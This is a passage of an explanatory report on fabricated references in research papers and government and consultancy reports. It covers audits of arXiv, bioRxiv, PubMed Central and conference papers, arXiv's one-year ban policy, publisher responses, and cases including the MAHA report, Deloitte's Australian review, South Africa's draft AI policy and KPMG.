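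arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, but they don't systematically check its references. The team obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025 the fabrication rate in rejected submissions was 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones, so the moderators were removing some of the worst papers for other reasons. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and the team estimates that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv still appeared there.

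Journals did little better. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, the team checked the published versions in PubMed Central and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This estimate leaves out papers that journals rejected, so journals may stop more than 15% of fabricated references. Of the 9,245 preprints that had an unmatched reference, only 3,992 had appeared elsewhere by December 2025, though some of the others were probably still under review.

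More prestigious journals offer only limited protection against fabricated references. The rate was clearly lower in the top tenth of journals, ranked by how highly cited their papers are, and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. In between, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

A survey in *GhostCite* (2026) suggests why so many fabricated references get through. Of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they paste ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 44.4% said they would do nothing about a suspicious reference. The sample is small, but respondents are unlikely to have exaggerated their own carelessness.

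### Citation-only entries

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, with no document attached to the entry. These citation-only entries are useful for old books and reports that nobody has digitised, but one published paper with a fabricated reference can also create an entry for a work that doesn't exist, which readers then find when they look up the title.

Zhao and colleagues counted references they could find only as citation-only entries or as titles in other papers' reference lists. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these works are real, including old books, but old books don't explain a sudden rise.

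*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a paper listed on Google Scholar, "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jail-breaking method for llms", by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, supposedly presented at a leading conference in 2024. The conference published no such paper, and the team found nothing with a similar title. At least two real papers cite it. Whoever cited it second may never have used a chatbot, since anyone could have copied the reference from Google Scholar.

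Models rarely invent the same reference twice, so when several papers cite the same non-existent work, copying is the likelier explanation. Copying also makes the fabrication harder to detect. Zhao's team required three citations so that a single fabricated reference would not count as proof that the work exists, but a fabricated reference copied into three papers would meet that requirement.

At least one fabricated reference matched a document that could be found online. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) describe a conference paper that cited an article missing from the place where it had supposedly appeared. They found the title on ResearchGate, where researchers can upload papers without review. The upload had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. It was dated the day of the submission deadline for the paper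 that cited it, and the same account has since added 40 similar papers. Nobody has established who uploaded it or why, but the reference would pass a check that searched only for its title.

### The Lancet audit

The smaller count comes from a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and four colleagues, published on 7 May 2026. They scanned 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed number. The team excluded the 23% without one.

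CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the check in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Software looked up the work that each identifier belonged to and compared it with the details printed in the paper. If they differed, the software filtered out harmless discrepancies and searched for the reference in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. The team recorded an ordinary error (a corrupted citation) if the work turned up under another identifier, and classed the reference as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

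The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch gives the number of references as 4,406, which seems to be a mistake. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) and a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, both from the researchers' own institutions, give 4,046.

In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, up to 18 February. As in Zhao's audit, most of the affected papers contained few fabrications, and 91% had only one or two. One exception was a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, which had 18 fabricated references out of 30. All 18 named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

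Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. This is worrying because doctors often read a review instead of the studies it covers. According to Columbia Nursing, other papers already cite some of the fabricated works, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

Some cases look like the work of paper mills rather than careless authors using chatbots. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers from 2025 that covered subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria and contained 15 fabricated references. The team considers this pattern typical of paper mills. It also acknowledges that more paper-mill activity and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes may have contributed to the rise.

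Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". The system used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors, and the team had validated it on 500 records. Flemyng said confidence in the results depends on how the team designed and tested the system and whether others can reproduce the work.

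This is a fair complaint about a short letter. The reported precision is 91%, so about one in eleven of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated, and without more detail nobody outside the team can tell how well that figure holds across years and journals. But the rise is hard to explain as system error. In 2023 the system flagged about four references per 10,000 papers. Even if all of those were mistakes, mistakes at that rate would account for only a small part of the 56.9 per 10,000 it flagged in early 2026.

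Mohammad Hosseini called the analysis "simplistic" because it treats all fabricated references alike. Some references support a paper's conclusions and practically serve as data, while others only fill out the introduction. The audit can't show how many findings rest on invented evidence, which is what a doctor would most want to know. Hosseini also called fabricated references the "tip of the iceberg" and considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations a bigger problem. Zhao's team agrees that citing real papers for claims they don't support is more common than fabrication and harder to detect. Neither audit could have found such citations, because both checked only whether the cited work exists.

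Topaz partly agrees with Hosseini about how much fabricated references matter. He told Retraction Watch that in many of the papers with one or two fabricated references, these were probably honest mistakes, and that they matter less when the references are incidental to the findings.

### Why the two audits differ so much

The Lancet team found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, or about 0.004%. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about 65 times as high. Zhao's team estimates that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet team found in more than three years.

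Timing explains some of the difference. The Lancet figure includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare, while Zhao's is for a single recent month. In the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references that quarter were fabricated. Zhao's figure is still about 20 times as high.

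Most of the remaining difference between the two audits probably comes from the PubMed numbers. PubMed assigns numbers only to papers in its index, so an invented paper has no correct number. The Lancet team could find a fabricated reference only if it carried a wrong number, either because a model made one up or because somebody attached the number of a different paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers or PubMed Central add many of these numbers automatically by matching each reference to the closest record. That is unconfirmed, but it would explain how an invented paper could get a real paper's number. The two audits would roughly agree if only about 5% of fabricated references carried a PubMed number and got through the Lancet team's filters.

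Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, set the two audits side by side and describe the Lancet sample as references with "a DOI or PubMed ID". HealthDay mentions only PubMed numbers, and the low count fits that better. Chatbots often supply a DOI with an invented paper, as GPT-4o did for 33 of its 35 fabricated references in the test by Linardon and colleagues. If a DOI had been enough, the Lancet team should have caught many more. (Badalova and Mayr also present Zhao's August rates as rates for the whole of 2025.)

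Topaz's team can point to particular references, which an editor can then correct. Its 91% precision means that most of the references it flagged were fabricated, but its method gives little indication of how many it missed. Zhao's team covers far more kinds of reference but can't identify individual fabrications, and a small error in its baseline would shift the total by thousands. Zhao's figure is the better guide to the size of the problem, and the Lancet figure is best read as a minimum. *Nature*'s separate estimate of tens of thousands of affected publications in 2025 is closer to Zhao's.

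### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers have only a few weeks to read each batch of papers. Several teams have checked conference papers for fabricated references. In the most detailed study, Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025.

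Those papers had about 742,000 references, too many to check by hand. The team concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, because good databases exist for both. Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers because their titles had no close match. The researchers then searched for the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first bad one in each paper.

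The study found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the rate was 3.7%. More than 100 of the affected EMNLP papers were in the main programme or in Findings, its companion collection of accepted papers. ACL published the study in July 2026.

The hand check was essential because only one in ten of the flagged papers had a bad reference. Most of the false alarms came from misread text or imperfect matching. Of the papers with a single flagged reference, 5% had a bad one, compared with 61% of those with four flagged references and all of those with nine or more.

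The true number of affected papers is probably higher, since the team skipped references to journals, books and other conferences. However, the team also counted references that resemble a real paper but get at least two important details wrong, and many of those would be corrupted citations rather than fabrications.

Bienz and colleagues checked the references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, before chatbots became available, and in 2025. They used software without AI and verified its results by hand. They found no fabricated references in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no author disclosed using it to generate citations. Finding no fabricated references in 2021 is evidence against the idea that people had always made these errors and nobody had looked.

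*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) studied large conferences on AI and computer security. It counted references to non-existent works and references with largely wrong author lists, but ignored small errors. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Papers checked | What the team counted | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2024 and 2025 | At least one fabricated or badly corrupted reference | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
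| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing, 2021 and 2025 | At least one title missing from the place cited | None in 2021, 3.7% in 2025 |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 papers on AI and security, 2020 to 2025 | At least one invalid or fabricated reference | 1.07% over the whole period |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two references to non-existent works or with largely wrong authors | About 5% |

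The rates are not directly comparable. *GhostCite*'s rate is low partly because it covers several years before ChatGPT, and *GhostCite* reports an 80.9% increase in 2025 alone. The rate from Russinovich's team is high even though a paper must have two bad references to be counted, perhaps because wrong author lists are common. When the 26 models in Topaz's test cited a real paper, authors were also the detail they most often got wrong.

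Smaller studies have had similar results. In the Netherlands, the share of articles that cite non-existent publications has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve, because they tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce one and failed. Published papers don't show a decline yet. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, confirmed 3 bad references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts are small and include real titles credited to the wrong researchers. Authors may also have used older or cheaper models, and references copied from earlier papers will keep appearing however good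 the models become.

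## How journals, conferences and arXiv responded

Zhao and colleagues estimate that nearly four in five fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. In May 2026, the month their audit appeared, arXiv announced that it could bar authors who submit such references from posting for a year. Journals and conferences mostly act against the paper rather than its authors, by rejecting, correcting or occasionally retracting it.

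### What gets an author banned from arXiv

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X on 14 May that arXiv bans authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote (Dietterich, 2026). After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. Dietterich cited arXiv's existing rule that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, whatever tools produced them.

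Dietterich gave fabricated references as one example of such evidence. Another was remarks the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary or a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers.

Some early reports made the rule sound broader than it is. Ars Technica (2026) reported that any inappropriate AI-produced content would lead to a ban, and Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) listed "errors" and "mistakes" among the grounds. In Dietterich's posts, that list describes what authors are responsible for, while a ban requires proof that they didn't check. A wrong page number alone shouldn't lead to a ban, nor should using a language model, which arXiv allows.

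"Incontrovertible" is a high standard for a reference to meet. A leftover chatbot remark shows that a model wrote the text and that nobody read it properly. A fabricated reference is weaker evidence, because the author may have copied it from another paper without using a model. A moderator may also fail to find a real but obscure work. The evidence is much stronger if other articles occupy the cited pages, or if several references in the same list can't be verified. The announcement doesn't specify how thorough the search must be.

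According to CERN Courier (2026), a detection algorithm identifies suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that are already public. Dietterich told 404 Media, in an email quoted by Slashdot, that a moderator then documents the problem and the section chair must confirm it. Authors get no warning for a first offence, but they can appeal. An author who cited a real but obscure work could presumably win an appeal by producing a copy of it.

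### Co-authors and the way back

Because every author is responsible for the whole paper, a ban can affect someone who never looked at the faulty reference. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes James Miller, an economics professor at Smith College, who asked what happens when a cited work is in a language that one author doesn't know. But checking that a work exists is much easier than judging what it says. Someone who can't read Japanese can still confirm that a Japanese journal published the article, and let a co-author judge whether it supports the claim.

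In a reply to Dietterich, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether arXiv would also ban him if someone put his name on an AI-written paper without his knowledge. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said in CERN Courier in July that co-authors share responsibility only if they all consented to being listed, and that arXiv would generally refer anyone who adds a name without permission to their institution. Another reply suggested asking co-authors to confirm their authorship, which seems better than investigating consent after somebody faces a ban.

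Physics papers can have thousands of authors, and arXiv would not suspend them all. It would ask the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, and might also suspend that person. Sigurðsson said arXiv has had several cases of members posting papers without their collaboration's approval, and of outsiders listing a collaboration as an author.

Ars Technica described the peer-review requirement as permanent, and Luca Ambrogioni, who teaches AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, complained that the policy amounted to a lifetime ban. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder policy, under which the author can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may then require peer-reviewed work, but it typically lifts that restriction after three such papers.

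That could still take a long time. An author who gets one paper a year through peer review would need about three more years, while a member of a busy laboratory might need only a few months. Newcomers are likely to find it hardest, and many of those at risk are newcomers. In the audit by Zhao's team, 32.1% of the last authors whose arXiv papers cited fabricated works had published nothing before 2023.

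### Objections to the ban

Ambrogioni accepted that false citations are more serious than a stray line of pasted text, but argued that papers are long and that errors slip in with any tool. Dietterich told *Nature* that if authors miss such simple things, you have to wonder what else they haven't checked. His argument is persuasive when half of a reference list is invented, but weaker when one reference in 60 is bad, which is closer to the usual case, because a careful experimenter may have been careless only with the bibliography. A year's ban seems harsh for a first offence of that kind. arXiv may make some allowance at reinstatement, since the conditions depend on the reason for the suspension.

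Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce the policy on this scale. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers a year would qualify, and that staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv punished only a few of them, authors would have little reason to change. His estimate may be low, because the count by Zhao's team for August 2025 implies more than 1,000 such papers on arXiv that month, even if each contained three fabricated references.

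Selective enforcement could still work if a few people cause much of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce a substantial share of low-quality AI papers. Zhao's team found fabricated references spread thinly over many papers. That seems to be evidence against such a concentration, though a few prolific authors could have written many of those papers.

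Another critic predicted on X that arXiv would be lenient with well-known researchers and prestigious institutions. Dietterich agreed that there could be bias, both in the moderators and in the "standard LLM detection algorithm" that selects papers for scrutiny, and invited researchers to study it. His reply shows that arXiv uses an AI-detection system at the first step, although The Next Web (2026) lists not needing one to enforce the policy as an advantage. The algorithm affects whose references a moderator examines, but not who is found guilty. An author whose prose looks machine-written is therefore more likely to be caught than one who makes the same error in more natural prose.

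Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objected that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this doesn't justify letting them post it on arXiv. He also said platforms need to work together, which partly concedes Khalil's point.

Anna Abalkina, a research-fraud investigator at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills. She thinks there are already plenty of rules but too few ways to enforce them.

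### Enforcement since May

arXiv does not seem to have published the number of authors it has banned. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, summarised an October report in *Nature* and mentioned that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over fabricated references. It gave no number, and this may only be a loose description of the announcement. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the rejection rate had risen, and that the number of papers held back for review had risen faster, but he didn't separate these by cause.

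The workload has grown since Richardson raised his objection. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Those submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland had warned that co-authors could get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

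arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who handle about 1,000 papers a day between them. Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models but was a long way from using them. It therefore seems likely that most authors who submit a fabricated reference still escape a ban. The ban may nevertheless make others check their references. The best test would be to repeat Zhao's audit on papers submitted after May and compare arXiv with a preprint site that has no such penalty.

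### What happens to a submission

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, used software to screen submissions for its 2026 meeting. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. They said they had rejected every paper they found to contain fabricated references, but declined to say how many.

The *Review of International Political Economy* is similarly strict. Its co-lead editor, Alison Johnston, received about 100 submissions in January 2026 and rejected 25% of them "because of fake references". She uses plagiarism-detection software to find references that match published ones only partly or oddly, then checks those by hand. Authors may not resubmit the rejected work to the journal. The figure covers one month at one journal, but it is far higher than the share the audits found in published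 papers. Part of the difference must be that editors like Johnston reject such papers before publication, so the audits don't count them.

The table compares what six publishers told Naddaf and Quill or Retraction Watch in spring 2026.

| Publisher | Submission | Published paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws it | Corrects it if the authors can document the error and show that the rest is reliable |
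| Taylor & Francis | Returns it to the author; usually rejects it if more than a small proportion of references are affected or the paper's integrity suffers | Was already investigating some of the papers *Nature* had flagged |
| Sage | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct | Promised to investigate the papers *Nature* had flagged |
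| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues | Promised to investigate the papers *Nature* had flagged |
| PLOS | Was exploring reference screening for all its journals | Does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct |
| Frontiers | Uses its own AI tool to flag possible problems | Gave no policy |

Taylor & Francis publishes Johnston's journal, but her rule is stricter than the company's. Under the company's policy, an author with two fabricated references out of 60 could delete them and resubmit. Deleting them corrects the list but doesn't show whether anyone read the other 58 works, so an editor should at least ask how the two got there.

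Frontiers said its checks flag possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. The checks also look for irrelevant and retracted works, and some flagged references turn out to be fine, so the figure is not a rate of fabrication.

Some evidence suggests that journals stop many bad references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. He sells the tool, and a flag isn't proof of an error. His figure also seems to conflict with what Zhao's team found, that most fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. Both could be right if editors reject many of the worst papers but rarely check the references in the ones they accept, because the team's finding covers only accepted papers.

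### Whether to retract a published paper

In a commentary accompanying the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. They reasoned that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. Under this policy, journals would retract up to 2,810 of the audited papers. Editors would first have to check each paper by hand, since the audit probably flagged some real works as fabricated.

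Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. He considers a correction more proportionate if only one or two references are fabricated and they are incidental to the findings. As many as 91% of the affected papers could fit that description, but nobody knows in how many the references were incidental. Even a single fabricated reference could be central to a paper, for example if it is the only evidence for the dose of a drug.

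David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the decision depends on the reference's role in the paper. He and Mohammad Hosseini have proposed treating some cases as research misconduct. In a review or a bibliometric study (one that analyses publications themselves), the cited works can serve as the data. Resnik and Hosseini regard it as data fabrication when the findings rest on cited works that don't exist. Hosseini thinks a journal must publish a correction even when the reference doesn't affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

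Suppose a review combines the results of 20 trials of a blood-pressure drug, and two of the trials don't exist. Bauchner and Rivara would retract it. Topaz presumably would too, despite the small number, because the review's conclusion depends on them. Resnik and Hosseini would call it misconduct. If the only fabricated reference supports a remark in the introduction about how common high blood pressure is, Bauchner and Rivara would still retract the review, while the others would probably correct it.

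Many reviews are harder to classify because they describe studies without combining their numbers. Every reference in such a review is to some degree part of its evidence, and authors and editors may disagree about which ones are incidental.

Suppose a laboratory tests the same drug on mice and reports its own measurements. A fabricated reference in the introduction doesn't change those measurements, so retraction would remove a possibly sound experiment from the literature. Topaz and Resnik would correct the paper. But if the paper cites the fabricated work for how the team measured blood pressure, readers can't check the method, and Topaz's test might support retraction unless the team can supply the details. The misconduct proposal wouldn't apply in either case, because it concerns reviews and bibliometric studies.

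Judging a fabricated reference by its role in the paper seems better than retracting every paper that contains one, because it keeps sound results available. However, an editor may have to rely on the same careless authors to explain which references matter. Springer Nature addresses this for published papers by requiring authors to show that the rest of the paper can be trusted. That is a reasonable condition for correcting a laboratory study, but a review should meet a higher standard, since reading the literature is most of the work its authors claim to have done.

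Calling fabricated citations misconduct raises the question of intent. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes an element of intent, and that institutions, not journals, decide whether a case meets that definition. An author who trusted a chatbot did not mean to invent a trial. But one reader of the article replied that failing to confirm that one's citations are authentic "borders on reckless behavior". This argument gets stronger every year, as it becomes harder for researchers to claim they didn't know that chatbots invent references.

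### How often publishers act

When Topaz's team finished the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing, which means they had acted on about 45. After the audit came out in May, Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers remained uncorrected and that action was "very rare". He was probably repeating the February figure, since the percentage is identical, and there does not seem to be a newer count.

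The figure shows that publishers rarely find these references on their own. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to reports, because the audit was still unpublished in February and some of the papers were only weeks old. The team wants publishers to screen their published papers and correct or retract those whose conclusions are compromised.

For now, readers are often the ones who catch fabricated references. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, was asked for two articles cited in a paper on bowel surgery in a Springer Nature journal. Retraction Watch reports that when she looked up the journal issues, she found different articles. Twelve of the paper's 14 references did not exist.

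Retraction can take months even in a short, well-publicised case. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and their deputy. At least nine of its 31 references were to non-existent articles or gave the wrong journals or authors. Taylor & Francis asked the three to verify their references, found that their answers did not resolve its concerns, and retracted the editorial on 12 November. Guillaume Cabanac, whose work was miscredited in the dental journal, thinks publishers should promptly post an expression of concern (a public warning attached to the paper) and only then decide whether to correct or retract it.

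## Fabricated sources in government and consultancy reports

Governments and consulting firms mostly decide for themselves how to respond to false sources in their reports, whereas journals have rules for correcting published papers, even if they are slow to apply them. In four prominent government and consultancy cases from 2025 and 2026, the responses ranged from unmarked edits to a partial refund and complete withdrawal.

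### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a 73-page report on chronic illness in children. Kennedy called its science "gold-standard". A week later, reporters looked up its sources and contacted the researchers it credited. NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not appear to exist.

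One citation credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a study of teenagers' mental health in *JAMA Pediatrics*. The cited issue contains no such study, and the DOI given for it does not work. Keyes said her team had worked on the subject but had not written that paper. Two other citations supported a claim that advertising had led doctors to prescribe more psychiatric drugs to children. They named *Pediatrics* and the *Journal of Child and Adolescent Psychopharmacology*, but neither journal lists the article attributed to it. One article was credited to the psychiatrist Robert Findling, whose university confirmed that he had not written it. The other named "M. B. Shah" as first author, but NOTUS could not find an ADHD researcher matching that name.

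The fourth credited Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, with an article on overprescribing steroids for asthma. Farber denied writing it or ever working with the other listed authors. He had published a similar study in *Pediatrics* in 2017, which probably explains why the attribution seemed plausible.

The MAHA report may contain fewer than seven fabricated citations. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counts four non-existent titles and attributes the other three to misreported findings. The report also contained many miscitations. It cited a review of antidepressants to show that therapy works at least as well as medication, but the review had not looked at therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

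The White House had already corrected some references on 27 May and noted the changes in five of the citations. When reporters found more errors on 29 May, it stopped marking changes and deleted the earlier notes. NOTUS found that officials had altered or replaced at least 18 citations, including all seven that reportedly did not exist. The epidemiologist David Michaels pointed out that noting corrections is basic practice at scientific journals. Readers of the report had to rely on journalists and archived copies to learn what had changed.

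The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". That could describe a broken link, but not a study that nobody wrote.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic, noticed that some of the sources looked wrong, and on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked the department about them.

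Emails that DEWR later released list the works in question. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. She had written *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* and blog posts with titles similar to the invented ones. Another was a 2012 law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams, also nonexistent. The reference to Terry Carney was closer to a corrupted citation, since he did have an article in the cited issue under a different title.

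Deloitte had also used one of the invented books as evidence of its research. A companion document, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists a review of academic literature among Deloitte's methods, with a footnote that gives the book as an example.

Deloitte attributed the invented court quotation to a real case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, which concerned a welfare debt. It credited "Justice Davis" with two sentences, at paragraphs 25 and 26, about who must prove that a debt is owed. In a second query, included in emails that DEWR released separately, the newspaper pointed out that the judge's name was Davies and that the 2019 orders contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. The citation Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case, just as the citations for the invented decisions in *Mata* belonged to unrelated cases.

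Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance. At the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources. Staff had checked the output but missed some of the errors.

This explanation fits some of the false references better than others. DEWR's later check of the footnotes has a column that seems to list Deloitte's proposed replacements. The replacement for one of the Crawford books was a chapter Crawford had co-written for a 2021 book from the same publisher, which a formatting tool could conceivably have garbled. The replacement for the Adams article was a 2014 piece about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, published in another journal. Formatting seems unlikely to have turned that into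 a 2012 article on social security.

DEWR had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing software code. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that nobody had told the department AI had caused the errors. The revised report of 26 September disclosed the use of AI for the approved code analysis, but not that Deloitte had also used it on the citations. According to a *Guardian* story copied in the AI Incident Database, Deloitte did not give AI as the reason for the errors.

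Rishniw also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte repaid it. That payment had depended on a report of professional quality, so it was probably the easiest part to reclaim. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance Department admitted to a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the press. In a letter to DEWR, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

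DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the first revision as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". In February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again to make further corrections, although Deloitte had told the department the previous September that the firm's chief risk officer had overseen a comprehensive review. By then Fortune had reported on fabricated research in a Deloitte report for another government client, in Canada.

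### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa published a draft national policy on AI for public comment on 10 April 2026. The news site News24 then found that the draft cited fictitious academic sources, which made up at least 10% of its academic references, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, and ITWeb (2026) reports that a government notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal official.

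Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* quotes Malatsi as calling the problem "not a mere technical issue", almost the opposite of the White House's response. Withdrawing the draft set the government back at least two months, because the comment period was due to end on 10 June. But a policy is easiest to withdraw while it is still a draft, and members of the public would otherwise have spent time commenting on proposals without knowing which had real evidence behind them.

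### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025 KPMG, another large consulting firm, published a report on how companies use "agentic" AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had reworded titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

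More seriously, GPTZero judged that 14 of the 33 traceable sources did not support KPMG's claims, seven partly supported them and 12 supported them. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI. In the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human staff.

KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the *Financial Times* had checked GPTZero's findings.

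### Why nobody checked

Outsiders discovered the fabricated sources in all four reports. Governments and consulting firms don't routinely send such documents to peer reviewers, and the people who approve them usually read them for their recommendations. South Africa's cabinet had approved the draft policy before News24 checked its references.

The Australian emails show that on 1 July, three days before the final report was due, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues" in the footnotes. Nine were broken links. The official had evidently tested the links, but the references to Crawford's books and Adams's article had none.

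Clients also have difficulty catching false sources because they hire consultants partly for expertise they lack, and they want the report on time. In court, by contrast, the opposing side benefits from finding a false citation. Consulting firms make their sources harder to check by leaving out authors and web addresses, which is why GPTZero could not trace 12 of KPMG's references.

A quick check is sometimes enough to find a fabricated source. If 10% of the references are fictitious, as in the South African case, someone who looks up 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. In the American report, which had seven false sources among 522 footnotes, the chance would be about 24%. Reviewers of a long report therefore need to check every reference, and a government could require its consultants to supply a copy of the cited page with each one. That requirement would have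 exposed the Crawford books before DEWR paid for the report.

### How an official report adds a second name

When NOTUS searched Google for the exact title of the invented asthma article, the only result was the government's own report. The fabricated citation originally had one real name attached, Farber's. Once the report repeated it, a newspaper could accurately write that a US government commission had found doctors overprescribing drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. A reader who checked would find the figure in a real report on a government website and might never see the fabricated reference cited for it.

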